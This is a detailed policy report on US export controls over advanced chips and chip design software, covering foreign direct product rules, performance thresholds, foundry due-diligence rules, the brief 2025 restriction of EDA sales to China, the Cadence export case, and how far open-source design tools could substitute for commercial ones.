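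Most advanced chips are made abroad, so neither their location nor their origin brings them under the EAR. BIS instead relies on foreign direct product rules, which extend the EAR to certain foreign-made items produced with US technology, software or equipment.

### Two routes: the software and the plant

BIS sets out ten of these rules in Section 734.9. Each covers certain items and adds a condition about their destination, buyer or use. A foreign-made chip can fall under a rule in either of two ways.

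The software route applies if the chip is the "direct product" of technology or software in one of the listed ECCNs. A direct product is roughly the immediate result of using that technology or software. Under the rules that matter most for chips, the technology or software must also be subject to the EAR.

The plant route applies if the chip comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software, or that has a "major component" that is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The equipment can be made outside the US. If a Japanese company uses listed US technology to build an etching machine, and a foundry can't make its chips without that machine, the foundry's chips meet this part of the rule.

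For AI chips, the main rule is the advanced computing rule in paragraph (h). In the April 2026 text, its software route lists 27 entries, three of which cover EDA tools: 3D991 (ordinary chip design), 3D992 (combining several dies in one package) and 3D993 (multipatterning). The entry for gate-all-around design software, 3D006, isn't on the list. This probably makes little difference, since a designer who uses a 3D006 optimiser will almost certainly also use some 3D991 tools.

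Several other rules can apply to chips that are too slow to count as AI chips:

| Rule | Foreign-made items covered | Condition | EDA entries in the software route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | AI chips, computers containing them, related technology | Any destination | 3D991, 3D992, 3D993 |
| Entity List, footnotes 1 and 4 | Any item | A company with that footnote is a party to the deal, or the item will go into its products | 3D991, 3D992, 3D993 |
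| Supercomputer | Any item | For a supercomputer in China or Macau | 3D991, 3D992, 3D993 |
| Russia and Belarus | Anything on the control list, and some other goods | Going to Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea | All software entries, including 3D006 |

Whether a chip needs a licence can therefore depend more on the buyer than on the chip itself. In October 2023, BIS applied the footnote 4 rule to 13 Chinese organisations that develop advanced chips. A foreign foundry that makes even a simple controller for one of them may need a licence.

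Whether a chip is the direct product of a layout program is debatable, because the program's immediate output is a file. BIS seems to think it can be, since it lists design software in rules about chips. But the question is unimportant for most advanced chips, because the rules can also reach them through the plant that makes them.

### What changes when the tools are open

Published software isn't subject to the EAR, so it can't trigger the software route in the advanced computing rule. If a team designs a chip entirely with Yosys, OpenROAD and KLayout, those programs don't make the chip subject to the EAR.

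The requirement that a chip be designed entirely with open tools is strict. If the team runs one commercial 3D991 program, such as Siemens' Calibre, for a final check before manufacture, it has used listed software. The list also includes 3E001 and 3E991, which cover some confidential process design kits (PDKs). A team that uses such a kit in the United States is using listed technology, even if all its programs are open. The foundry may also use listed US technology in its own process.

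The plant route doesn't depend on how the chip was designed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that producing advanced-node chips requires US technology, software and tools. If that is right, nearly every foundry that can make a fast AI chip has at least one essential machine that meets that route's test.

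The choice of tools therefore matters only in the right-hand column of this table, assuming that the chip meets the rule's other conditions:

| Design tools | Plant has essential equipment derived from listed US technology | Plant has none |
|---|---|---|
| Some listed commercial tools | Subject to the EAR by both routes | Subject to the EAR by the software route |
| Published tools only | Subject to the EAR by the plant route | Outside these routes, unless other listed technology was involved |

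Open tools could make more difference to the layout file. The advanced computing rule covers technology for producing AI chips as well as the chips. It specifically mentions technology for making a mask, wafer or die, if that technology was developed by a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A layout file appears to fit that description.

Suppose a company in Shanghai lays out an AI chip with commercial US tools. The design file can be subject to the EAR even if nobody in the United States has ever had it, and the company may need a licence to send it to a foundry in Taiwan. If the company used only published tools and no listed technology, the file wouldn't be covered as a product of controlled software or technology, and a file made in an office could hardly be covered as the product of a plant. The file might then be outside the EAR, but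 the chips the foundry made from it would still be subject to the EAR.

### How fast is too fast?

Whether an AI chip that is subject to the EAR needs a licence depends mainly on ECCN 3A090, which measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Neural networks consist largely of these operations. The formula counts each one as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work with several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value among them.

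Suppose an accelerator laid out entirely with open tools can perform 400 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which a vendor would advertise as 800 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is 2 × 400 × 8 = 6,400. With 16-bit numbers it performs 100 trillion per second, for a TPP of 3,200, so the higher 8-bit figure counts. That is well above 4,800, the main threshold in 3A090.a, the stricter part of the entry.

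Halving the clock speed would reduce the accelerator's TPP to 3,200, but 3A090.a also covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres, counting only dies made with non-planar transistors such as FinFETs. If the accelerator's die measures 400 square millimetres, its density is 3,200 ÷ 400 = 8, so it is still covered.

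Spreading the same circuits over 600 square millimetres would lower the density to about 5.3. The chip would then fall under 3A090.b, which covers somewhat less powerful data-centre chips, instead of 3A090.a. The designer would have to bring the TPP below 1,600 to avoid both paragraphs regardless of die size, which means running the chip at less than a quarter of its original speed. A chip that isn't designed or marketed for data centres is covered only if its TPP is 4,800 or more.

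The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set these limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after finding that some chips just outside its 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips it restricted. BIS mentions no change to the thresholds in the summary of its November 2026 rule. Neither calculation depends on the software used to design the chip.

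#### Where the accelerator can go

If a foundry in Taiwan makes the accelerator, a German customer can generally receive it without a licence, but a customer in Shanghai can't. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule requires licences for shipments to three country groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes). It also requires them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. A customer in one of those five countries is exempt if it has a US headquarters or parent and the exporter reports the shipments.

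The license requirement also applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by having the chips delivered to an office in Germany. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review, so the bureau no longer presumes that it will refuse every application for China.

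The November rule restricts data centres that serve companies based in those places if the combined TPP, in one data centre or across several linked ones, is above 12 million. At a TPP of 6,400 each, 1,875 of these accelerators would reach that threshold.

### What the foundry has to assume

A foundry can't easily calculate the total processing performance (TPP) of a customer's chip. It is hard to judge performance from the layout file the foundry receives, and its contract may forbid it from analysing the customer's confidential design. Some customers also lie, and BIS reports persistent attempts to get around its controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

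Until 2025, BIS relied mainly on warning signs, such as a chip with more than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory in AI accelerators. But BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the 3A090 limits. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have another company combine them in one powerful package.

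In January 2025, BIS introduced a rule that a foundry or packaging company exporting an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres, unless it can show otherwise in one of the approved ways. The term covers logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or below, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which includes all FinFET and gate-all-around logic chips. A modest network chip with such transistors therefore starts out with the same presumed classification as an AI accelerator.

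The Bureau of Industry and Security provided three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that it has few enough transistors.
- An approved packaging company packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

Overcoming the presumption helps only designers whose chips are below the limits. The accelerator with a TPP of 6,400 would fall under 3A090.a even if an approved company had designed it.

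#### Counting transistors

The limit for an attestation is 30 billion transistors in the final package. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed from 2029 on. BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028.

The foundry calculates the official transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results for all the dies in the package. It does not count the actual transistors. For example, if a start-up's network chip measures 300 square millimetres and the process can fit 90 million transistors into each, the official count is 90 million × 300 = 27 billion, which is below the limit.

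This method could slightly disadvantage a designer whose tools pack circuits less tightly. If an open placement tool needed 350 square millimetres for the same circuit, the official count would be 31.5 billion, even though the chip would have about the same number of actual transistors. The foundry could no longer rely on the 30 billion limit, and the designer would have to shrink the chip, obtain approved status or, if the chip has no HBM, wait for the higher limit in 2027.

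#### Approved and authorised designers

BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Others can apply to an interagency committee, which considers their compliance record, ownership, history of buying advanced chips and ability to prevent diversion. A company isn't eligible if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

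Authorised status was meant to let other low-risk designers keep working. Until 13 April 2026, a designer based in Taiwan or one of two groups of mostly allied countries qualified if it had no such parent or location and agreed to give the foundry information about itself. The foundry had to send this information to BIS every quarter, along with a questionnaire about the designer and details of the chips it had sold.

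Since that date, the designer has also had to apply for approved status, and its authorisation ends 180 days after it applies. A start-up in Taiwan that applied on 1 December 2026 would be authorised until 30 May 2027. If the committee hadn't approved the start-up by then, the start-up would have to rely on the transistor count.

### The November 2026 changes for chip designers

The November 2026 rule removed the transistor-count routes for many designers. BIS says in its summary that the change affects designers in destinations for which AI chips need a licence, and that the agency wants oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. Morrison Foerster says the location of the designer's ultimate parent also matters.

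The most specific account is a Korean trade press article, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). It reports that an attestation from a foundry or an approved packager no longer works if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in one of the five countries added in November. In those cases, only approved or authorised status still works.

For the start-up's 27-billion-transistor network chip, the result depends on who designed it:

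| Designer | Approved or authorised status | Transistor count |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up in Taiwan, no foreign parent | Can apply for approval, and is authorised for 180 days | Still available |
| Start-up in Singapore, no foreign parent | Can apply for approval | No longer available |
| German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Not eligible | No longer available |
| Company in Shanghai | Not eligible | No longer available |

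The Singaporean start-up can't become an authorised designer while it waits for approval, because Singapore isn't in the country groups that qualify. The last two companies can't overcome the presumption, so a foundry that wants to ship them the network chip has to treat it as a 3A090.a chip and apply for a licence, even if the chip's TPP is only 100.

According to 이, the purpose is to stop Chinese investors from setting up shell companies in South-East Asia that split an AI chip into dies below the transistor limit and order them from foundries in Korea or Taiwan. He also reports that small design companies without approved status were the main users of the routes BIS has narrowed.

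The change probably affects users of open tools more than large chip companies, though BIS doesn't mention the tools. Apple and Nvidia were on the approved list from the start. A new company that chose open tools to save money has no export record to show the committee and no history of buying advanced chips. If it is in Singapore or Brazil, it may have to wait for approval or a licence before its foundry can deliver a chip, even one far below the 3A090 limits.

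A planar chip made on an older process, such as 28 nanometres, or 130 nanometres with the open SKY130 kit, isn't an applicable advanced logic chip, so the presumption doesn't apply. The foundry still has to check the customer against the Entity List.

### Chips made at a Chinese foundry

If a Chinese company has the accelerator made at a foundry in China, the chip is probably still subject to the EAR. The plant route applies to factories anywhere outside the United States, so it covers a Chinese foundry if an essential machine there is derived from listed US technology. With a TPP of 6,400, the accelerator falls under 3A090.a, and even a transfer within China needs a licence.

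In practice, BIS has little control over that transaction. The checks on foundries depend on companies that want to keep access to US equipment and customers, and that are willing to question their clients and report to BIS. A Chinese foundry serving a Chinese designer has much less reason to question its client or report to BIS, particularly if the foundry is already on the Entity List. Its attestation also wouldn't count if it packaged the chip in China. The chip's legal status matters more when someone outside China wants to buy it, because a foreign company that resells a chip subject to the EAR can face US penalties.

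The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore concentrates on what Chinese foundries need to make such chips. McGuire (2025) told a congressional committee that manufacturing equipment accounts for 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced factory. BIS slides describe two direct product rules aimed at this equipment, one for "fabs of concern" and one for certain machines going to Macau and arms-embargoed countries.

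The first of these took effect in December 2024 and initially applied to 16 organisations marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List. In January 2025, BIS extended it to any facility in Macau or an arms-embargoed country that produces advanced logic or memory chips, even if the owner is not listed. It covers many foreign-made machines if they contain a chip from a plant with US-derived equipment. Nearly all modern machines contain chips, so this condition is easy to meet.

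For some of this equipment, BIS has also removed the usual 25% allowance for US content. A single US-made chip on the control list can bring such a machine under the EAR, whatever the chip's share of the machine's price. For one class of lithography machine, BIS makes an exception if the country that first exported the machine has its own export control on it. BIS notes that Japan introduced such a control in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024.

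None of these equipment rules depends on how anyone designs the chips. A foundry that can't get the machines can't make the accelerator, even if its customer has a perfect layout made with free software.

Design tools would become legally important if China built an advanced foundry without any essential equipment derived from listed US technology. Chips made there would not be subject to the EAR by the plant route. A chip designed with Cadence or Synopsys software could still be subject by the software route, but one designed with published tools, and without other listed technology, would not be subject by either. BIS said in January 2025 that advanced production requires US technology, which implies that no such foundry existed then. Factories for older chips are easier to equip without US technology, but most of their products need no licence unless they are going to Russia, a supercomputer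 or a listed company.

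## What did restricting commercial design software in 2025 do?

For about six weeks in mid-2025, BIS cut Chinese customers off from new design software, updates and much of the technical support provided by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The restriction did not affect software they had already installed. Synopsys's sales for the quarter seem to have fallen only slightly short of its forecast, and none of the three vendors reported customers moving to other tools, open-source or proprietary. The government lifted the restriction before most customers' licence keys would have run out, so the episode is a poor test of what a long ban would do.

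### Forty days

On 23 May 2025, BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to send Chinese customers software under 3D991, the entry for ordinary chip design tools, or technology under 3E991. Cadence's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, gives the most precise public account of the terms. The requirement applied if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere in the world, and it covered transfers within China as well as exports. Siemens received a letter dated the same day.

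Synopsys (2025) announced that it had received its own letter on 29 May, a day after publishing its quarterly results and forecasts, and was withdrawing the forecasts. On 30 May it told its staff in China to block sales and deliveries and stop taking orders, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). It also disabled Chinese customers' access to SolvNetPlus, its support portal.

The halt applied to foreign companies' employees at Chinese sites, so a German chipmaker's design office in Shanghai, for example, lost access too. Judging by the wording in Cadence's filing, a Chinese company's office in Singapore might still have been able to buy software for its own use. BIS's rules on AI chips close that gap by basing restrictions on where a company has its headquarters.

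By mid-June, Synopsys had resumed some sales of hardware and IP (ready-made circuit designs that customers build into their chips), according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), which cites Reuters. It had also reopened its support portal, but without some of the documents on design software. Synopsys still couldn't sell its main tools or take on new customers.

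The hardware sales make sense because EDA hardware has its own entry, 3B991, which wasn't among those Cadence listed. The IP sales are harder to explain, since Cadence has sold IP that falls under 3E991. Either Synopsys resumed selling only less controlled IP, or its letter had different terms. Synopsys didn't give the ECCNs in its public statements.

BIS withdrew the requirements on 2 July. Hemmelgarn announced the next day that Siemens had restored full access, while Cadence and Synopsys (2025) were still restoring access. The restriction had lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys.

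BIS said it restricted the software because of the risk that it would reach the Chinese military, but the timing suggests that trade was at least as important. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban as a response to China's slow approval of rare earth exports, and as probably a negotiating tactic. In June, the two governments agreed that China would ease its curbs on critical minerals. BIS lifted the software restrictions less than a month later, though nothing suggests that the military risk had changed in that time.

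### How three letters could replace a rule

BIS used "is informed" letters, in which it tells a company that particular exports need a licence. The company must then comply as with any other licence requirement in the EAR. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, in *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*, the requirements bind only the companies that receive the letters.

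BIS can do this without a new rule because existing regulations give it the power. The U.S. Department of Justice's criminal charge against Cadence, *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, mentions a letter that BIS sent the company in November 2021 under Section 744.21(b). BIS warned that one customer, Central South CAD Center, posed an unacceptable risk of acting as a front for China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS gave a similar reason in 2025, an unacceptable risk of military use or diversion, so it probably relied on the same section.

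The 2021 letter named one customer, while the 2025 letters covered a whole country. Kirkland & Ellis call this a novel use of the tool, but note that BIS had used it a month earlier to stop Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China and other arms-embargoed countries.

Letters suit the EDA market because it has so few large suppliers. TrendForce put the combined share of Synopsys (32%), Cadence (29%) and Siemens (13%) at 74% of world sales in 2024. BIS could restrict most of the market by sending three letters, without a public comment period, and could withdraw them just as quickly. However, a smaller vendor of 3D991 software could have kept selling to China unless it received a letter too.

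#### Why a letter can't reach published code

A letter of this kind adds a licence requirement for items that are already subject to the EAR. It doesn't change which items those are, so it can't apply to published software. If Cadence had put the complete source code of one of its programs on a public website in June 2025, Chinese companies could have downloaded it despite the letter.

If BIS had written to OpenROAD's developers instead, it could have required them to get a licence before emailing an unpublished fix to Shanghai, because that fix would be subject to the EAR. It couldn't have used the letter to require a licence for downloads of the public release. To do that, BIS would have to amend the regulations, which exclude published software.

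A similar restriction on open-source software would also be harder to apply in practice. Synopsys has contracts with its customers and knows who they are, so it could carry out BIS's instructions within a day. An open project has no customer list, and anyone with a copy of the code can host it.

### What a vendor can withhold

Customers still depend on the vendor after installing a commercial design tool. Kirkland & Ellis advised that the letters didn't affect copies already installed in China but did stop updates, patches and other services.

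#### Keys

The strongest form of control is the licence key, a file or code that the program needs to run. TrendForce, citing the Chinese technology site Mydrivers, reports that Synopsys's contracts usually last two to three and a half years and that the company issues a new key each year.

A key has the same ECCN as the program it unlocks, so during the restriction the vendors needed a licence to send Chinese customers even a renewal key. BIS had made this explicit in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024), which added Section 734.19(b) and mentions keys for chip design tools.

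A key for hardware is classified under the software entry that matches the hardware's own entry. In BIS's example, the key for equipment under 5A992 falls under 5D992. An emulator is a machine that imitates a chip so that engineers can test the design before manufacture. If an emulator is under 3B991, then by the same logic its key would fall under 3D991. A vendor could then have shipped the emulator to Shanghai in June 2025, but not the key needed to switch it on.

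Mydrivers concluded that Chinese designers could keep using Synopsys's tools at least until their contracts ended, and could then maintain the tools themselves. That seems optimistic. If the keys last a year, a customer with two years left on its contract would still have needed a new key within twelve months, and Synopsys couldn't have sent one without an export licence. The tools wouldn't start without a valid key, even if the customer could maintain them.

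The ban did so little because it was short. As a rough estimate, if renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, about 9% of yearly license keys would have come up for renewal during the 34 days it applied to Synopsys (34 ÷ 365). A full-year ban would have covered every renewal, and some customers might then have turned to pirated copies, a problem the vendors' working group had already raised in 2022.

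#### Updates, support and foundry files

Updates matter because foundries keep changing their processes. A foundry tests particular versions of commercial tools with its process design kit (PDK) and writes many of its rule files for those tools. It may not have certified an old version for its newest kit, and a designer using that version may have trouble getting a layout accepted. The letters didn't bind the foundries, which could still send their own files to Chinese customers, but those files are of limited use without a tool version that can read them.

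The technical support that comes with commercial design software is easy to underrate. According to BIS's order against Cadence, engineers installed and repaired equipment at the military university and discussed technical problems with the users. In a 2019 account plan, Cadence's Chinese sales team promised strong support for the customer's 7-nanometre project.

Open tools have few of these points of control:

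| What users need | Commercial tools during the restriction | Open tools |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | A new or renewed key needed a licence | No keys |
| Updates | Vendors had to stop sending them | Anyone can download them or write their own |
| Support | Synopsys closed its portal, then partly reopened it | Public forums stay open, but private technical help can need a licence |
| Foundry certification | Customers had to stay on the versions they had | Users often have to check the tools against a foundry's rules themselves |

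The last row shows both a gap in US control and a disadvantage for users of open tools. A company that never had a certified tool can't lose access to one, but it has less assurance that its chip will work.

### Effects on sales and customers

#### The vendors

Synopsys and Cadence each got less than 20% of their revenue from China when the letters arrived. Neither has published how much it lost because of them, but Synopsys's withdrawn forecast allows a rough estimate.

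Synopsys had expected sales of $1.76–1.79 billion for the quarter to July 2025, according to Hart's *Synopsys Scraps Outlook on Chinese Export Restrictions*. *Synopsys lifts 3QFY26 sales, raises full-year outlook* (Chang, 2026) reports revenue of $2.48 billion for the same quarter of 2026, up 42.4% from a year earlier. That implies revenue of about $1.74 billion in the quarter of the ban, roughly $20 million below the bottom of the forecast and $50 million below the top.

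For comparison, 20% of the expected revenue would be about $355 million. The restriction covered 34 of the quarter's 92 days, so if sales came in evenly, it could have affected at most about $130 million of Chinese revenue. The shortfall may well have been smaller, because some sales resumed in June and customers could place delayed orders in July.

These figures can't isolate the effect of the letters. Sales outside China may also have differed from the forecast, in either direction. Synopsys completed its purchase of Ansys in July 2025, which may have added revenue that the forecast left out and hidden part of the loss. The purchase also makes the 2026 growth look larger, and Chang attributes the strong results to spending on AI chips. The results show that the company as a whole recovered, but not whether its Chinese business did.

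Investors valued access to China. Synopsys and Cadence shares each rose as much as 6% the day after the restrictions ended, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025).

China could also pressure the vendors. TrendForce, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in June that China's antitrust regulator was delaying approval of the $35 billion Ansys deal. An export restriction can hurt a vendor well beyond lost sales if the vendor needs Chinese approval for a merger.

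#### Chinese designers and their alternatives

The Chinese design firms Brite Semiconductor and VeriSilicon have said they use Synopsys and Cadence software, so they were exposed to the restriction. Neither the vendors' statements nor the news reports name a chip that the ban delayed. The restriction probably caused the most difficulty for companies that needed a first licence, a renewed key or a bug fix during those weeks. A company halfway through a design with a valid key could carry on.

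The restriction gave Empyrean, a Chinese EDA vendor, an opportunity to win customers, since the three restricted vendors dominated the Chinese market. But the restricted vendors' filings don't show that customers switched. Cadence did warn investors that some might have obtained "third-party replacements" during the restriction, but the warning was part of a long list of risks, which companies include to protect themselves from lawsuits.

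Even a rise in Empyrean's sales would be hard to attribute to these six weeks, because China was already trying to make its chip industry independent of foreign suppliers, and companies had reason to buy Chinese tools before the letters arrived. The restrictions may have a more important effect on later decisions, since a manager who has seen the US government suddenly cut off ordinary design software has good reason to pay for a second supplier, even if the first is better.

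There is equally little evidence that companies switched to open-source tools. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens don't mention a switch in their statements, and neither do Reuters or TrendForce in their coverage. This isn't surprising, because changing tools mid-project means rebuilding scripts and repeating checks, which could easily take longer than the restriction lasted. Companies may have tried open-source tools without announcing it, but the episode gives no good reason to think many did.

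### How Cadence's software reached a military university

On 28 July 2025, less than four weeks after BIS withdrew the letters, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. The case covered sales to the National University of Defense Technology under the alias Central South CAD Center, and later transfers to Phytium, a chip design company linked to both. The conduct ran from February 2015 to April 2021, so it was unrelated to the letters, but it shows how restricted tools can reach restricted buyers.

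Export restrictions didn't stop Cadence from selling to a listed university through an ordinary sales account under an alias. After the listing, Cadence's head of sales in China emailed colleagues to use the alias in English and the university's real name only in Chinese characters, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Cadence's database gave the customer's address as 54 Beiya Road, which doesn't exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. In 2020, a credit manager remarked that there was nothing about the customer online in English. Cadence exported another $15.6 million of goods to it after that discussion.

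Separate software sales made up only $2.6 million, or about 6%, of the $45.3 million total in BIS's order. Sales of EDA hardware made up about $22.0 million, chip design IP $10.8 million, and loans of hardware with related software $9.9 million. Even a perfect free replacement for the software wouldn't have given the university the emulators or the IP.

Cadence's US lawyers discovered the connection in September 2020, during stricter checks that followed a change to Section 744.21. The company stopped selling to the alias, then agreed to move its contracts to Phytium. Between November 2020 and February 2021 it transferred software and IP that it had reason to know had already been exported illegally. It cut off Phytium in March 2021, days before BIS put that company on the Entity List.

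Cadence agreed to criminal penalties of nearly $118 million and a civil penalty of $95.3 million. Each agency credits part of what Cadence pays the other, so the total is just over $140.6 million, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). The plea agreement needed a judge's approval. BIS also required two internal audits, with reports due in March 2027 and March 2028.

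The case can support two conclusions about the 2025 letters. One is that BIS needed better checks on customers more than it needed a wider rule, because these sales were already illegal. The other is that a wider rule could have helped, because a licence requirement for every customer in China would have applied to Central South CAD Center under any name, and a licence application might have exposed the false address years earlier. That requirement would also have produced thousands of applications from ordinary companies.

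Licence keys prevented Huawei, SMIC and Mikron from using most of what they downloaded, but didn't stop the university, because Cadence's own staff were treating it as a valued customer.

### What BIS restricts in December 2026

BIS hasn't reimposed the 2025 requirements in any published rule, and its November 2026 rule doesn't appear to touch ordinary design software. A vendor's position now depends on the tool and the customer:

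| Sale to China | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3D991 tool, ordinary design company | No licence needed |
| 3D991 tool, company on the Entity List | Licence needed |
| 3D991 tool, military user or use | Can need a licence |
| 3D991 tool, supercomputer or advanced chip factory | Can need a licence |
| Multi-die (3D992) or multipatterning (3D993) tool | Stricter entries than 3D991 |
| Gate-all-around tool (3D006) | Licence needed |

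The vendors didn't get general permission to export when the letters ended. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* reports that BIS lifted restrictions on the pipeline operator Enterprise Products Partners the same day, but told it that it still had to follow every other part of the EAR and keep records of its shipments.

The second row of the table may soon cover more companies. BIS has suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies, but if it lets the suspension end on 10 January 2027, vendors will need a licence to sell those affiliates 3D991 software or send them renewal keys.

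BIS could also send new letters at any time. It doesn't have to publish them, so customers might first learn of a restriction from a vendor's filing or when their support account stops working.

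## Do open tools weaken controls on design software?

Restricted companies can use open tools to design simple chips on older processes, but so far not a leading AI chip. In tests with an academic 7-nanometre kit, designs from an open flow took up more than 50% more area and used about two to five times as much power as those from a commercial flow. An AI accelerator has thousands of times as many transistors as the largest chip that a factory has made from a fully open flow. AI agents could change this, and in 2026 experiments they improved open design tools at low cost.

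### Erosion, irrelevance or a long-run base

A control on software works only if the restricted customer can't get something similar elsewhere. In *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?*, Kleinhans (2022) calls EDA a chokepoint because only the three big vendors cover every design step for every type of chip. A free tool that did the same job would break that oligopoly, and BIS couldn't refuse a licence for downloading it. The tool wouldn't have to be as good, because a designer with no other choice would accept a slower chip.

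Kleinhans accepts this argument for older processes but not for the most advanced ones. He also quotes a Cadence blogger who thought in 2018 that OpenROAD could take a lot of revenue from Cadence even if it only worked for less advanced chips. The blogger pointed out that people had once laughed at Linux.

Kleinhans thinks open tools are nearly irrelevant to the most advanced chips, at least this decade. He doubts that the tools will mature enough, that foundries will publish design kits for their best processes, or that enough competitive open circuit blocks will exist. According to SemiWiki, a trade site, TSMC will probably never open its 3-nanometre kit. If they are right, the United States can restrict commercial tools while funding open ones, as Kleinhans recommends.

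A third view is that open code matters mainly as a base for later tools. In *Agentic AI for Physical Design R&D*, Ghose, Kahng and colleagues (2026) expect AI agents to transform open tools before proprietary ones, because outsiders' agents can read and change the open tools' source code. They don't discuss export controls, but a restricted company could run its own agents on the same public code. Chinese vendors could also have human engineers build closed products on that code.

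These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different chips and different dates.

### Who needs a substitute?

An ordinary Chinese chip company can still buy 3D991 tools in December 2026, so it has little reason to design a FinFET chip with weaker free ones. Open tools matter more to a company on the Entity List, such as Huawei, and to anyone in China who wants gate-all-around tools but can't get a licence. Open tools would matter to every Chinese designer if BIS repeated its 2025 letters and left them in force for years.

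To design a leading AI accelerator without US commercial tools, one of these companies would need programs that can handle a very large circuit and produce a compact, efficient layout. It would also need reliable timing figures, physical checks that the foundry accepts, a process design kit (PDK) that its tools can read, and ready-made blocks such as memory interfaces.

### What open tools can do for an AI accelerator

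#### Scale

*Basilisk* (2025) describes what its designers believed was the largest chip made with open designs, open tools and an open kit. The chip, also called Basilisk, has one 64-bit processor core, runs Linux and was made with IHP's 130-nanometre process. Its size is 2.7 million gate equivalents (each the area of a simple logic gate with about four transistors), or roughly 11 million transistors. BIS's limit for presuming that an advanced chip isn't an AI accelerator is 30 billion transistors, nearly 3,000 times as many.

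The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty. An accelerator is mostly copies of one block that designers lay out once, so the tools don't have to place 30 billion transistors individually. But they still have to connect the copies and route power and a clock signal to all of them.

The most ambitious open project on a newer process is SeyrITA, an AI chip for GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometre process. In *End-to-end Open Source Platforms in the era of Domain-Specific Design Automation*, Benini calls it the first large 22-nanometre design with open tools and says his team was running into problems daily. The wires on the lowest metal layer are 80 nanometres apart, centre to centre, compared with 420 on IHP's process. Two layers also need double patterning, so the router must assign each wire to one of two printing passes.

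By fixing the tools and tuning their settings, the team raised the design's clock speed from 231 to 360 MHz and reduced its size from 7.7 to 4.5 million gate equivalents. The size of the improvement also shows how poor the first result was. The team planned to send the layout to the foundry in early 2026, but that plan doesn't show that the chip works. In September 2026, *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* described several European student and research chips. The universities used open tools at 130 nanometres and commercial tools at 22 nanometres.

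OpenROAD's documentation lists more than 600 "silicon-ready" tapeouts on processes down to 12 nanometres. Another page of the documentation lists over 600 on the 130- and 180-nanometre open kits, so the first figure is easy to misread. *The OpenROAD Project* describes a 12-nanometre "tape-in" from 2020, meaning that the layout passed the physical, electrical and timing checks, not necessarily that a factory made the chip.

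#### Area and power

Jiang, Kahng and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research*, ran three small designs through an open flow and an unnamed commercial flow. They used Cadence's Innovus program to measure both sets of results. The designs were an encryption circuit (aes), the Ibex processor and an image compressor (jpeg). The figures below come from their results:

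| Design | Academic kit | Extra cell area with open flow | Power, open ÷ commercial | Layout rule violations, open (commercial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aes | 45 nm | 25% | 2.3 | 0 (0) |
| Ibex | 45 nm | 34% | 1.7 | 0 (0) |
| jpeg | 45 nm | 38% | 1.8 | 0 (0) |
| aes | 7 nm | 59% | 4.7 | 161 (0) |
| Ibex | 7 nm | 55% | 2.1 | 564 (0) |
| jpeg | 7 nm | 60% | 1.9 | 1,249 (3) |

The gap in area is wider at 7 nanometres than at 45, and the open flow also begins to leave layout errors that a factory wouldn't accept. Jiang and colleagues warn against reading their results as a contest between tools. They stopped the routers after 20 rounds, which can leave errors that more rounds would fix, and a real 7-nanometre process has rules that the academic kit omits. Still, the open flow probably wouldn't do better on the real process than on the simplified one.

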